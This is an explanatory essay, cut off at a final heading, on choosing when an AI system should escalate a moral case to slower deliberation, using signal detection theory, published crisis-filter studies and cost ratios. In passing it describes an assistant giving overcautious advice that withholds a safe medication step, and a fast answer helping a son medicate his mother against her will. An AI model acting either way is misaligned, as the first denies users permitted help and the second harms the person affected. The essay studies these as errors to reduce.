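# Setting the threshold at which an AI system stops to deliberate about a moral case

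## The two errors a deliberation trigger can make

Many AI systems answer most requests immediately and reserve extended reasoning for a minority of them. This saves time and computation, and the quick answer is good enough for ordinary requests. But the designer has to decide in advance which cases get extended reasoning. That decision matters most in moral cases, where someone's health may be at stake or one person may be about to override another's wishes. A wrong answer given quickly in such a case can do harm that a little more thought would have prevented.

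The *fast process* decides a case at once, without extended reasoning. *Deliberation* is reasoning about one case that is slower and uses more resources, whether done by the AI system itself, a second model or a person. The *trigger* scores each incoming case and sends it to deliberation if the score, or probability, is above the *deliberation threshold*. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a working example, in which automated monitoring picks out conversations about self-harm and trained reviewers then decide whether to alert a person the user has nominated.

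A man tells a general-purpose assistant that his mother is 81 and keeps leaving her evening tablets, and he asks whether he can crush them into her yoghurt. The assistant's fast process treats this as a common question, explains that some tablets can safely go into food and others cannot, and suggests asking a pharmacist. This is a good answer if the mother has trouble swallowing. But if she is of sound mind and has decided against the tablets, the assistant has helped her son medicate her against her will. If the assistant deliberated, it might notice that "keeps leaving" is ambiguous and ask the son why she leaves them.

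A deliberation trigger should find *target cases*, which are cases that the fast process would decide wrongly, with moral harm, and that sound deliberation could correct. This definition excludes grave cases that the fast process already handles well and cases that no amount of reasoning would improve. A trigger that reacted to the subject alone would be of little use because it would select too many other cases. More than five percent of all ChatGPT messages concern health, according to The Decoder's *More than five percent of ChatGPT messages worldwide are about health*, so a trigger that reacted to every health message would send at least 50,000 of every million messages to deliberation, most of them questions about bills, insurance or ordinary symptoms.

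### Four outcomes

A case either is or is not a target case, and the trigger either flags it or lets it pass. That gives four outcomes, and the medication example can illustrate each one.

| | Target case | Any other case |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger sends it to deliberation** | *Hit.* The mother has refused the tablets; deliberation notices and the answer changes. | *False alarm.* The mother asked for crushed tablets because she cannot swallow them; deliberation returns the answer the fast process would have given. |
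| **Trigger lets it pass** | *Missed case.* The mother has refused, but the son writes only that she is "being fussy"; he gets his instructions. | *Correct pass.* The son asks whether the tablets go with food; the quick answer is right. |

A false alarm leaves a record of a deliberation that changed nothing, but a missed case usually leaves no record, because the system answered without deliberating and the son has no reason to complain.

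A trigger raises a false alarm when the fast process would have handled the case well without deliberation, even if the subject is disturbing. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs a classifier (a small model that sorts text into categories) on conversations at Claude.ai. It flags fictional scenarios centred on suicide as well as signs of real suicidal thinking, and a flag brings up a banner with helplines. If the model was already handling a novelist's story well, the banner is a false alarm, though it does little harm.

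Two rates describe the trigger's performance, one for each column of the table. *Sensitivity*, also called the hit rate or recall, is the share of target cases that the trigger flags. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of all other cases that it flags. Medical papers often report *specificity* instead, which is one minus the false-alarm rate.

### Overlapping scores and a movable threshold

Signal detection theory, which connects these two rates, came out of radar, where strong random electrical noise can look like a weak echo from an aircraft. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox worked out a general mathematical treatment of the problem in 1954. In the same year, Tanner and Swets applied it to psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to perception, using observers who had to say whether a faint flash of light had appeared. They assumed that an observer always has some evidence and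 chooses how much to require before saying yes, whereas older accounts supposed a fixed sensory limit below which a person detects nothing. Green and Swets published the field's standard textbook, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, in 1966, and the theory later spread to medicine, weather forecasting and aircraft inspection.

The model uses only one number per case, the trigger's score. Suppose the scores for ordinary cases form a bell curve, and the scores for target cases form a second bell curve with a higher average. If the curves did not overlap, a threshold between them would make no errors, but they nearly always do. For example, the son whose mother cannot swallow and the son whose mother refuses may write almost the same message, and the trigger can score only the message.

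Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Better Decisions through Science*, explain the consequence with a hypothetical test for glaucoma, an eye disease that tends to raise the fluid pressure in the eye. Readings below 10 always mean a healthy eye and readings above 40 always mean disease, while readings in between can come from either. A threshold of 20 catches 90 percent of diseased eyes but wrongly flags 50 percent of healthy ones. A threshold of 35 wrongly flags almost no healthy eyes but misses more than half of the diseased ones. The test is the same in both cases, and moving the threshold within the range where the readings overlap reduces one error only by increasing the other.

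The distance between the curves has a standard measure, *d′* (pronounced "d-prime"), which gives the gap between the two averages in standard deviations. If both curves are normal and equally wide, it follows directly from the two rates:

d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. A sensitivity of 95 percent gives z = 1.64 and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent gives z = −2.33, so a trigger with these rates has a d′ of about 3.97. A d′ of zero means that the scores do not help distinguish target cases from other cases.

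Moving the threshold does not change d′. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, a longer review by Swets, Dawes and Monahan, illustrates this with mammograms. A radiologist who acts when the probability of cancer reaches 5 percent might find 80 percent of cancers and alarm 20 percent of healthy women. Acting at 2 percent might find 95 percent of cancers and alarm 50 percent of healthy women. The formula gives practically the same d′ for both settings, 1.68 for the stricter and 1.64 for the looser. The looser setting detects 15 more of every hundred cancers but raises 30 more false alarms per hundred healthy women. Whether it is the better setting depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which d′ does not measure.

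The *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic) plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. The name comes from radar, and Swets and colleagues trace the first use of such curves to the assessment of radar equipment in the Second World War. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is so strict that the trigger flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where it flags everything. A worthless score gives a straight diagonal, and a better one gives a curve that bows towards the top left. The area under the curve measures the score's quality. It is 0.5 for the diagonal, 1 for a perfect score and 0.85 for the hypothetical glaucoma test. Choosing a threshold means choosing a point on the curve, and a formula gives that point once we know how much each kind of error matters and how rare target cases are.

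The designer needs better evidence, and so a different curve, to reduce both errors together. In one study that Swets and colleagues describe, radiologists in community hospitals first read mammograms in their usual way. Months later they rated the same images using a checklist of features that specialists had drawn up, and a statistical rule turned the ratings into a probability of cancer. With that probability, the general radiologists became as accurate as specialists who used the checklist. The equivalent for the medication assistant might be a trigger that uses the whole conversation, including an earlier remark that the mother "has had enough of pills", instead of only the last message.

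### Why most alarms are false when target cases are rare

Neither the ROC curve nor d′ depends on how common target cases are, because each of the two rates looks at one column of the table at a time. Whoever has to handle the flagged cases sees the top row instead, hits and false alarms mixed together. The share of flagged cases that really are target cases is the trigger's *precision*, which medicine calls positive predictive value. It depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of all incoming cases that are target cases:

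precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))]

Realistic base rates can be very low. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.05 percent of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent, and that 0.15 percent of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. It estimated that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.01 percent of messages and among 0.07 percent of weekly users. OpenAI warned that these estimates might change materially as its methods improved. Its later posts on the subject, in February and May 2026, give no new estimate, and Hawaii Public Radio's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (August 2026) still used the 0.15 percent figure.

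This example uses a million messages, of which 500 carry such signs, and for now treats all 500 as target cases. It assumes a trigger with a sensitivity of 95 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. These rates were chosen to represent a good trigger; OpenAI has not reported them for any system. The trigger flags 475 of the 500 target cases and misses 25. It also flags 1 percent of the other 999,500 messages, which is 9,995 false alarms. Of the 10,470 flagged messages, 475 are target cases, which is a precision of 4.5 percent, or about 21 false alarms for every hit.

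The next table shows this trigger at higher and lower thresholds, using the equal-width bell curves described above, and then adds a trigger with a better score.

| Trigger | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity | Hits | Missed cases | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 3.97, strict threshold | 0.1% | 81% | 405 | 95 | about 1,000 | 29% |
| d′ = 3.97, threshold as assumed | 1% | 95% | 475 | 25 | 9,995 | 4.5% |
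| d′ = 3.97, loose threshold | 5% | 99% | 495 | 5 | 49,975 | 1.0% |
| d′ = 5, strict threshold | 0.1% | 97% | 486 | 14 | about 1,000 | 33% |

Moving from the middle setting to the loose one catches 20 more target cases but adds almost 40,000 deliberations. Moving to the strict one instead removes about 9,000 false alarms but misses 70 more target cases. Only the trigger in the last row makes fewer errors of both kinds than the assumed trigger, and two-thirds of its flags are still false.

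Sensitivity has little influence on precision at these base rates. A trigger that caught all 500 target cases at the same 1 percent false-alarm rate would have a precision of 4.8 percent instead of 4.5. For half of all flags to be correct at 95 percent sensitivity, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 2,100. Swets and colleagues describe the same difficulty in aircraft inspection. A very loose threshold would catch more of the wing cracks that can kill everyone on board, but cracks are so rare that it would also ground an unworkable number of sound aircraft.

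Precision also depends on whether the trigger scores users or messages. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users. If a trigger with the assumed rates scored each of them once a week, it would correctly flag about 1.28 million of the 1.35 million people with explicit signs, and wrongly flag about 9 million others. Precision would be 12.5 percent, nearly three times the figure for messages, because the base rate is three times as high.

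### How realistic the assumed rates are

Published tests come close to the assumed rates in some conditions and fall well short in others. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested a crisis filter made by Verily Life Sciences, the health technology company that employs most of them. They ran it on 1,800 simulated messages and on 794 messages from a safety dataset assembled by the chip maker NVIDIA, using clinicians' labels as the correct answers. They also compared it with two general-purpose filters. The d′ values below apply the formula given earlier to the rates they report. The last column is their projection for a setting in which 0.5 percent of messages show a crisis.

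| Filter | Messages | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | d′ | Precision at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily | Simulated | 99.0% | 0.8% | 4.7 | 38% |
| Verily | NVIDIA dataset | 98.2% | 14.1% | 3.2 | 3.4% |
| OpenAI moderation model | Simulated | 41.9% | 0.1% | 2.9 | 68% |
| OpenAI moderation model | NVIDIA dataset | 88.2% | 10.1% | 2.5 | 4.2% |
| NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails | Simulated | 75.9% | 24.4% | 1.4 | 1.5% |
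| NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails | NVIDIA dataset | 90.7% | 11.4% | 2.5 | 3.8% |

On the simulated messages, Verily's filter did slightly better than the assumed trigger. On the other dataset, its false-alarm rate was more than seventeen times as high. At OpenAI's base rate of 0.05 percent, the filter's precision would be 5.8 percent with the rates from the simulated messages and about 0.35 percent with those from the other dataset. With the same settings, the OpenAI model behaved like a very strict trigger on one dataset and a fairly loose one on the other. In its first row, it had high precision but missed 523 of 900 crises. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the two general filters because they do not cover all the kinds of crisis in Verily's set, such as neglect. All the messages were single and in English, and real conversations are harder.

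*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audits real conversations on the mental-health app Ash. The app's maker, Slingshot AI, carried out the audit with academic co-authors. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing the results of the app's screening model, and confirmed signs of suicide risk or self-harm in 6. The model had flagged 11 conversations, including all 6 of these. Its false-alarm rate was therefore 0.8 percent and its precision was 54.5 percent, compared with the 4.5 percent above. Most of the difference comes from the base rate, which was 1 percent on an app that people open to talk about their mental health. At a base rate of 0.05 percent, the same model would have a precision of about 5.6 percent. Its sensitivity was 100 percent, but that estimate is based on only six cases and has a 95 percent confidence interval of 54 to 100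 percent.

The audit's threshold for flagging conversations also changed over time. The screening model read each conversation four times. In September 2025, one positive reading was enough for a flag, and 576 of 10,000 conversations were flagged. By December, the auditors required three positive readings out of four, a rule that would have dropped 318 of the September flags. In none of those 318 conversations had someone at risk gone without crisis resources, so the stricter rule would not have missed any such case in that batch.

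An outside test from October 2026 is less encouraging about sensitivity. The Youth AI Safety Institute of Common Sense Media, a media watchdog, put more than 4,000 prompts to ChatGPT before and after the launch of its version for teenagers. Clinical experts had marked 201 of the prompts as requiring crisis resources, and Raj reports in *OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children* that 26 percent of the responses to these prompts after the launch named no medical resource. Crisis detection fell below the institute's 95 percent bar in three of the five categories of severe harm. OpenAI disputes the findings. The Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026) quotes its objection that most of the testing may have ended before parental controls were fully active. That objection bears more on the missing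 alerts to parents, which the institute also reported, than on the chatbot's answers. Because all 201 prompts called for a referral, they can reveal misses but not false alarms.

All of these studies measure how well a system detects signs of a crisis, but a message with such signs is a target case only if the fast process would have handled it badly. Target cases can therefore be much rarer than messages with signs of a crisis. In the random sample, Ash had already offered crisis resources in all 6 of the conversations that clinicians confirmed. Across the full 20,000 conversations, Stamatis and colleagues found 3 in which it had not, or 0.015 percent. This is a company's count of one particular failure in its own product, and the random sample alone cannot rule out a rate as high as 0.5 percent. If the base rate of target cases were 0.015 percent, the trigger with 95 percent sensitivity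 and a 1 percent false-alarm rate would have a precision of 1.4 percent, or about 70 false alarms for every hit.

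## Deciding which cases should trigger deliberation

To count a trigger's errors, a tester needs to know which cases the trigger should have flagged. In the earlier example, 500 of a million messages carry signs of suicidal thinking, and the trigger flags 475 of them. Suppose the fast process would mishandle only 150 of the 500, and the trigger catches these as reliably as the rest. If only the 150 count as target cases, the same 10,470 flags contain about 143 hits and 10,327 false alarms, and missed cases fall from 25 to about 7.

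### Three definitions of a target case

The simplest definition counts a case if the message raises a moral question, which labellers can judge by reading the message alone. A second definition, the one adopted so far, counts a case if deliberation would change the decision for the better. To apply it, labellers have to know what the fast process would answer, what deliberation would answer, and enough of the facts to say which is better. A third definition counts a case if a reasonable judge would have wanted deliberation, given only what the system knew beforehand.

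| Case | Moral content | Deliberation would improve the answer | Reasonable judge would want deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. A son writes that his mother "keeps leaving" her tablets and asks whether he can crush them into her yoghurt. She has refused them. | No | Yes | Yes |
| B. Another son sends the same message. His mother cannot swallow tablets. | No | No | Yes |
| C. A student asks for the arguments for and against hiding medicine in food. The quick answer is good. | Yes | No | No |
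| D. A daughter asks whether it is wrong to hide heart tablets from her father, who has dementia and spits them out. The quick answer already sends her to his doctor. | Yes | No | Yes |
| E. A son asks only whether the tablets go with yoghurt. His mother has refused them, and deliberation would lead to a question that brings this out. | No | Yes | No |

The "moral content" column is based on a labeller who looks for an explicit moral question. A more suspicious labeller might also find one in A and B.

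One possible trigger reacts to moral vocabulary and flags C and D. Another reacts to signs that the person receiving the medicine may object, and flags A, B and D.

| Definition | Trigger for moral vocabulary | Trigger for possible objections |
|---|---|---|
| Moral content | 0 missed, 0 false alarms | 1 missed, 2 false alarms |
| Deliberation would improve the answer | 2 missed, 2 false alarms | 1 missed, 2 false alarms |
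| Reasonable judge would want deliberation | 2 missed, 1 false alarm | 0 missed, 0 false alarms |

Each trigger scores perfectly under one definition, so a developer who chose the definition after seeing the results could make either trigger look faultless.

Moral content is a poor criterion for deciding which cases should trigger deliberation. It includes the student's question, which needs no deliberation, and excludes the cases of both sons whose mothers have refused. It is better to select the cases that deliberation would improve, because this tracks harm more closely. However, no trigger can identify those cases perfectly, because A and B have identical messages and E looks like many harmless questions about food.

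The reasonable-judge definition is fairer to the trigger because it considers only what the message could reveal. But the judge's answer already depends on how many needless deliberations the judge would accept for each useful one. Suppose 100 sons send the message in A and B, and 10 of the mothers have refused. Deliberating on all 100 means nine needless deliberations for each useful one. A judge who would accept 20 wants deliberation here, and a judge who would accept only 5 does not. Labels from such judges are a bad basis for setting a threshold because they already depend on each judge's own threshold. They are more useful after a tester finds a missed case and wants to know whether the trigger should have caught it from the message or needed more information.

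Deliberation can also change an answer for the worse. *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview by the machine ethics research group MINT Lab, describes a 2023 experiment by Ma and colleagues in which step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy on a set of moral questions by 4 percent. Prompts that led the model through counterfactual versions of the case raised accuracy by 9 to 16 percent. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a tester should still record every deliberation that made a good answer worse. These cases count as false alarms, and they do more harm than false alarms that only waste time.

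### Choosing a reference standard

To judge which answer was better, testers need a *reference standard*, a procedure whose verdict they treat as correct. The main candidates are an expert panel, the people affected, and full deliberation by the system itself.

An expert panel can supply reasons as well as verdicts. For *MOREBENCH* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning, Chiu and colleagues recruited 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy. These experts wrote 23,018 criteria for judging reasoning about 1,000 scenarios, and a second expert reviewed each set of criteria. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically harmful) to +3 (critically important). When two experts independently checked whether model answers met the criteria, they agreed well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement).

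Experts can agree about whether an answer meets a criterion even if the criterion is badly written. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) checked the benchmark's criteria against its own instructions, which required each criterion to reflect what most good answers would include. One language model looked for violations and rewrote the criteria that had them, and a second reviewed the rewrites. This changed 44 percent of the 11,450 public criteria. The average score of 13 tested models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3, so some of the apparent failures came from the wording of the criteria. It is hard to say how many, because language models did both the rewriting and the marking, and a more general criterion is easier to meet. Two small models scored 89 and nearly 90 under the new wording, close to the best score of 92, which suggests that the revised criteria may be too lenient.

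Affected people can also report facts and harms that no panel of experts could reconstruct, such as why a particular mother leaves her tablets. But the mother may never learn that the conversation took place, and her son, who could rate the answer, may be pleased with it. People who report a harm judge with hindsight, so their evidence is more useful for establishing what happened than for deciding what the system should have suspected.

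Researchers often turn to paid online respondents instead. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) notes the objection that these workers do not represent the people a system affects. A newer problem is that many of their responses may be fraudulent or inauthentic. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of between 30 and 90 percent on recruitment platforms, and a study in which language models had a part in up to 45 percent of survey submissions.

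Full deliberation by the system is the easiest standard to apply. The tester runs it on a random sample of cases, including ones the trigger let pass, and checks whether the answers change. This can cover far more cases than a panel could read, but it cannot reveal an error that the fast process and deliberation share. If both interpret "keeps leaving her tablets" as forgetfulness, their answers agree and the tester records that the trigger was right to let the case pass.

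Such errors can make a trigger look much better than it is. Suppose the system's own deliberation had identified the 500 target cases in the earlier example, of which the trigger catches 475, for a measured sensitivity of 95 percent. Suppose also that the system gets another 100 cases wrong however long it reasons, and that the trigger misses them because it relies on the same model. Its true sensitivity is 475 out of 600, or 79 percent. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues raise the same objection to using one language model to grade another's moral sensitivity, since the grader must already have the ability being tested. A well-argued answer does not prove that the system judged the case well, either. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) recounts a warning by Haas and colleagues that a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without stable commitments underneath.

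A judge that is a different model will share fewer of these errors, but the results then depend on which model the tester picks. MINT Lab describes a 2025 study by Sachdeva and van Nuenen that tested seven models on more than 10,000 moral disputes from Reddit. Agreement between models ranged from −0.64 to 0.34, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

Combining the standards makes sense because their weaknesses differ. The system's own deliberation can cover a large sample of cases, while a panel reviews a smaller random sample. The panel's sample must include cases where the quick and deliberated answers agree, because errors shared by both answers can only be found in those cases. Testers should ask affected people what happened when they can reach them, but leave the verdict to the panel.

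### When labellers disagree

Human labellers often give the same case different labels, and the usual remedy is a majority vote. This treats a three-to-two split like a unanimous verdict. It can also produce inconsistent results, a problem Snoswell and colleagues raise about combining moral judgments generally. Suppose three labellers think a case needs deliberation only if the mother is of sound mind and has refused the tablets. One believes both conditions hold, one believes only the first does, and one believes only the second does. A majority accepts each condition, but a majority also concludes that the case does not need deliberation.

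Some researchers use the opposite rule and count a label if even one labeller gave it. This catches more of the subtle cases, but it also includes every careless or idiosyncratic label.

Probabilistic labels, also called soft labels, keep the uncertainty. Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, applied them to moral judgments in text. They took three existing collections of tweets, Reddit comments and news passages, about 106,000 texts in all, to which 683 people had given some 263,000 labels. The labels recorded whether a text expressed any of five kinds of moral concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Their statistical model, a variant of one known as Dawid–Skene, estimates how common each label is and how reliable each labeller is, and combines the two:

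P(true label is k) ∝ π(k) × θ₁(k, y₁) × θ₂(k, y₂) × …

Here π(k) is the share of texts whose true label is k, and θⱼ(k, yⱼ) is the probability that labeller j would give the label yⱼ if k were true. In an invented example, 10 percent of texts have moral content. One careful labeller flags 90 percent of the texts with moral content and 10 percent of those without it. Two cautious labellers each flag 50 percent of the texts with moral content and 5 percent of those without it. If the careful labeller flags a text and the two cautious ones don't, the odds that it has moral content are (0.1 ÷ 0.9) × (0.9 ÷ 0.1) × (0.5 ÷ 0.95)², or about 0.28 to 1, which is a probability of 22 percent.

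Suppose a trigger meant to catch moral content lets through 100 texts that some labellers, but not a majority, marked as moral. Under a majority vote, none of these texts count as missed cases. All 100 count if one labeller's mark is enough, and the expected number is 22 under the probabilistic labels.

Skorski and Landowska then compared three language models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick) with the human labellers. On average, the models missed 19.4 percent of the moral concerns that their method judged present, while the humans missed 52.7 percent. The models also had a higher false-alarm rate, 16.1 percent compared with 10.1 percent for the humans. Kozminski University's *Does AI have a “better conscience” than we do?*, a popular account of the work, argues that misses are the dangerous errors and that some oversensitivity is tolerable. That may hold for a moderator's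 queue with many harmful posts. But when cases that need deliberation are rare, a trigger with the models' false-alarm rate would needlessly start deliberation on about 161,000 of every million messages.

The models also did worse than their averages suggest on the question closest to a trigger's task, which is whether a text has any moral content. Their balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, was 62 to 74 percent on Reddit comments, where human labellers averaged 75 percent. On tweets it was 68 to 77 percent, compared with 72 percent for humans. Trained labellers often disagreed with each other on this question too. Their agreement scores in these two collections were 0.34 and 0.38, so two labellers would give the same answer for only about two texts in three. This is another reason not to define target cases by whether they have moral content.

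Soft labels are also limited because the statistical model assumes that each text has one true label and that labellers depart from it by mistake. If a minority of labellers hold a different moral view, the model gives their labels less weight, as if they were unreliable. Snoswell and colleagues argue that reasonable people disagree about most moral problems above a certain level of complexity, and that these problems then have no single correct verdict. They would instead judge an answer by whether it falls within the range that reasonable people could defend.

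A tester can respect that point by keeping contested cases as a separate class. MoralChoice, a dataset used in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026), is divided this way. In 687 of its scenarios, one action is clearly preferable, such as helping a hit-and-run victim. In the other 680, both actions break some common moral rule, as when a relative asks for help to die. The tester would calculate a trigger's sensitivity and false-alarm rate on the clear cases and separately report the share of contested cases it flagged. The rule for calling a case contested, such as a probability between 20 and 80 percent, has to be set before the test. Otherwise a developer could reclassify embarrassing misses as contested.

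Labellers should also give separate answers on what the system ought to say and whether it ought to deliberate, because the panel may agree unanimously that case D calls for deliberation even if it never agrees on what to tell the daughter.

### Cases that do not announce the moral question

In most published tests, researchers tell the model that it is facing a moral problem. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the ethical abilities of language models. Almost all of them used scenarios in which the writer had already picked out the morally relevant features. By their assessment, only one paper, which used text-based adventure games, made the model find those features in a raw stream of information. Only 3 papers examined whether a model could recognize that it needed more information, as the assistant must when a son says that his mother "keeps leaving"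 her tablets. The survey covers what researchers have tested, so it doesn't establish how well models would do at these tasks.

*MOREBENCH* gives some indication of how well models identify relevant considerations, although its scenarios are explicit dilemmas. The reasoning of 14 models from 2025 met an average of 52.7 percent of its criteria for this, ranging from 32.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 69.1 percent for a large Qwen3 model. The same models met 81.1 percent of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice. A model can therefore give an inoffensive answer while leaving out much of what experts thought relevant.

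These scores partly reflect what the models were asked to do. When Zhu and Lazar asked three leading models to write marking criteria for 100 of the scenarios, their lists covered 83.6 to 89.0 percent of the experts' criteria by weight. The models' open-ended answers to the same scenarios had scored only 68.2 to 71.9 percent. The models could evidently identify many considerations that they left out when simply asked for an analysis. This matters for a trigger because nobody asks the fast process to list the moral considerations in a question about yoghurt, so it may miss some that the model could identify if asked.

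Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested the difference more directly. They first gave six models 12 vignettes from published datasets, and 590 people compared the models' answers with those of lay respondents. Four of the models did significantly better than the lay respondents at identifying the morally relevant features, and none did worse. The researchers then wrote 12 new scenarios that buried the relevant features among irrelevant details, and on these several models did significantly worse than people. MINT Lab reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's coefficient on this task fell from 0.14 to −0.35, which means its chance of beating the human answer in a head-to-head comparison fell from about 53 percent to about 41 percent.

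Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones look better. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues added irrelevant details, emotional anecdotes or unrelated chat histories to 1,000 moral vignettes and asked eight models from 2026 to list the relevant features. The lists stayed much the same, with average similarity scores of 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists about unrelated cases. But the researchers point out that a model that gave the same generic list every time would also score well. They also ran the models at high reasoning effort and told them to look for moral features, so the result is better evidence about deliberation than about the fast process.

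Shaw and colleagues came closer to testing a fast process, because in one of their experiments the models had to choose an action immediately, without reasoning first. An unpleasant but irrelevant anecdote before the scenario made one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, over 30 percent less likely on average to choose the action that followed the moral rule, even in clear cases. GPT-4.1's choices changed much less, and several of the changes were not statistically significant. Reasoning may explain some of the difference between these results and the stable lists, but the models and measures differ too much to tell.

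A test set of obvious dilemmas would therefore overstate a trigger's sensitivity. The trigger for moral vocabulary will catch every message asking whether it is wrong to hide tablets from someone who refuses them, but it will miss one from a son who writes that his mother is "being fussy". Testers can guard against this by writing each case in several versions: one with the moral question stated, one with the same facts in neutral words, and one with those facts among irrelevant details of the week's shopping and appointments. The set also needs harmless cases full of moral language, such as the student's essay, and pairs like A and B in which the same message comes from different circumstances. Real conversations are the best source of wording, but they rarely reveal why the mother left her tablets. The writer of a constructed case decides the reason, so the labeller can know it even though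 it is not in the trigger's input.

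## Putting a price on needless deliberation and on missed cases

A designer setting the threshold must weigh the harm of errors as well as count them, because a false alarm and a missed case rarely do equal harm. Needless deliberation might make a man wait half a minute for advice about yoghurt, whereas a missed case might involve a woman whose son hides tablets in her food, taking away her control over what enters her body. To compare the two harms, the designer needs a *cost ratio*, the number of needless deliberations worth accepting to avoid one missed case.

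### What a false alarm costs

Computation is the easiest cost to measure because the developer pays for it. Extended reasoning uses more computation than a quick answer, and a second model or a human reviewer adds to the expense.

The delay to the user is usually trivial, but in an emergency it can be fatal. If a daughter writes that her father has just swallowed a week's supply of heart tablets, the system should tell her at once to call an ambulance. The fast process can do that, so deliberating first would be a very harmful false alarm. A system can avoid most of this harm by giving urgent instructions immediately and deliberating only about the rest of the answer. Emergencies need this separate rule because a handful of them would dominate any average estimate of the harm from delay.

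Deliberation also interrupts people, because it often ends in a question. The son whose mother cannot swallow tablets has to explain himself, and he may feel that the assistant suspects him. Sometimes deliberation replaces a good answer with an overcautious one. The assistant might tell this son to see a doctor before crushing a tablet that is safe to crush, and his mother would miss her evening dose.

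The next table puts invented prices on these four costs for the medication assistant.

| Cost | What 1,000 false alarms involve | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 1,000 deliberations at 2 cents each | $20 |
| Delay | 1,000 waits of 30 seconds, at $24 an hour | $200 |
| Interruption | 200 unnecessary questions taking a minute each, at $24 an hour | $80 |
| Overcautious answers | 20 worse answers at $35 each | $700 |
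| Total | | $1,000 |

At these prices, a false alarm costs $1 on average, of which computation accounts for 2 cents. A developer that counted only its own computing bill would set the price of a false alarm fifty times too low.

Deliberation can also do moral harm if people can see it. In the essay *Persons, Character and Morality*, the philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. If the man reasons that she is his wife and that morality permits saving one's wife in such situations, he has had "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped that the first thought would be enough. Similarly, if a user writes that her father died an hour ago and asks whom to call, an assistant that visibly weighed whether to help before answering would hurt her, even if its advice was good.

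Experiments suggest that whether people think worse of someone for deliberating depends on the kind of decision. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Tetlock and colleagues asked people to judge a hospital administrator who could pay for an operation to save a child or spend the money on other hospital needs. People thought worse of him if he took a long time to decide, even when he chose to save the child. But when he had to choose between the lives of two children, they thought better of him for deliberating at length. In *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character* (2013), Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro found that speed makes judgments of character more extreme. Deciding quickly made people think better of someone who returned a wallet he had found, and worse of someone who kept it.

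Both studies concern judgments of people, and users may react differently to a machine's pauses. If the results also apply to AI systems, visible deliberation is most damaging when the right answer seems obvious, and may even be welcome when there are serious moral reasons for both options. The table omits this harm because a system can avoid much of it by keeping its reasoning private and brief.

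### What a missed case costs

The cost of a missed case is the part of the harm that deliberation would have prevented:

cost of a missed case = harm × chance that deliberation would have averted it

This chance is below 100 percent because the assistant might deliberate and still overlook the ambiguity in "keeps leaving her tablets", or it might ask the right question and get a false answer. Suppose the harm in a missed case averages $1,000 and deliberation would avert it half the time. Then a missed case costs $500, and if a false alarm costs $1, the cost ratio is 500.

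*Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (Kaivanto and Steel, 2019) gives a medical example of this calculation, using cost estimates for lead poisoning that DeBaun and Sox published in 1991. An undetected case cost $6,159, mostly in lost earning capacity and similar indirect losses. A detected case still cost $4,361, because treatment is expensive and does not undo all the damage. Missing a case therefore added $1,798. A false positive added $105 to the cost of testing a healthy person, so one missed case cost about as much as 17 false positives. Counting the whole indirect loss of $6,096 as the cost of missing a case would have given a ratio of 58, more than three times too high.

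By the same reasoning, missing some terrible cases counts as only a small loss. Kaivanto and Steel point out that little may be lost by failing to diagnose a disease that has no effective treatment.

Rare disasters make the average harm hard to estimate. If one missed case in every thousand ended in a death, and the designer valued that death at $10 million, the average harm would rise from $1,000 to $11,000 and the cost ratio from 500 to 5,500. A few hundred observed cases could easily include no deaths, and the designer would then miss the larger figure. Separate ratios are therefore safer for kinds of case that differ greatly in their worst outcomes, such as questions about vitamins and questions about heart drugs.

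### Asking people for the ratio

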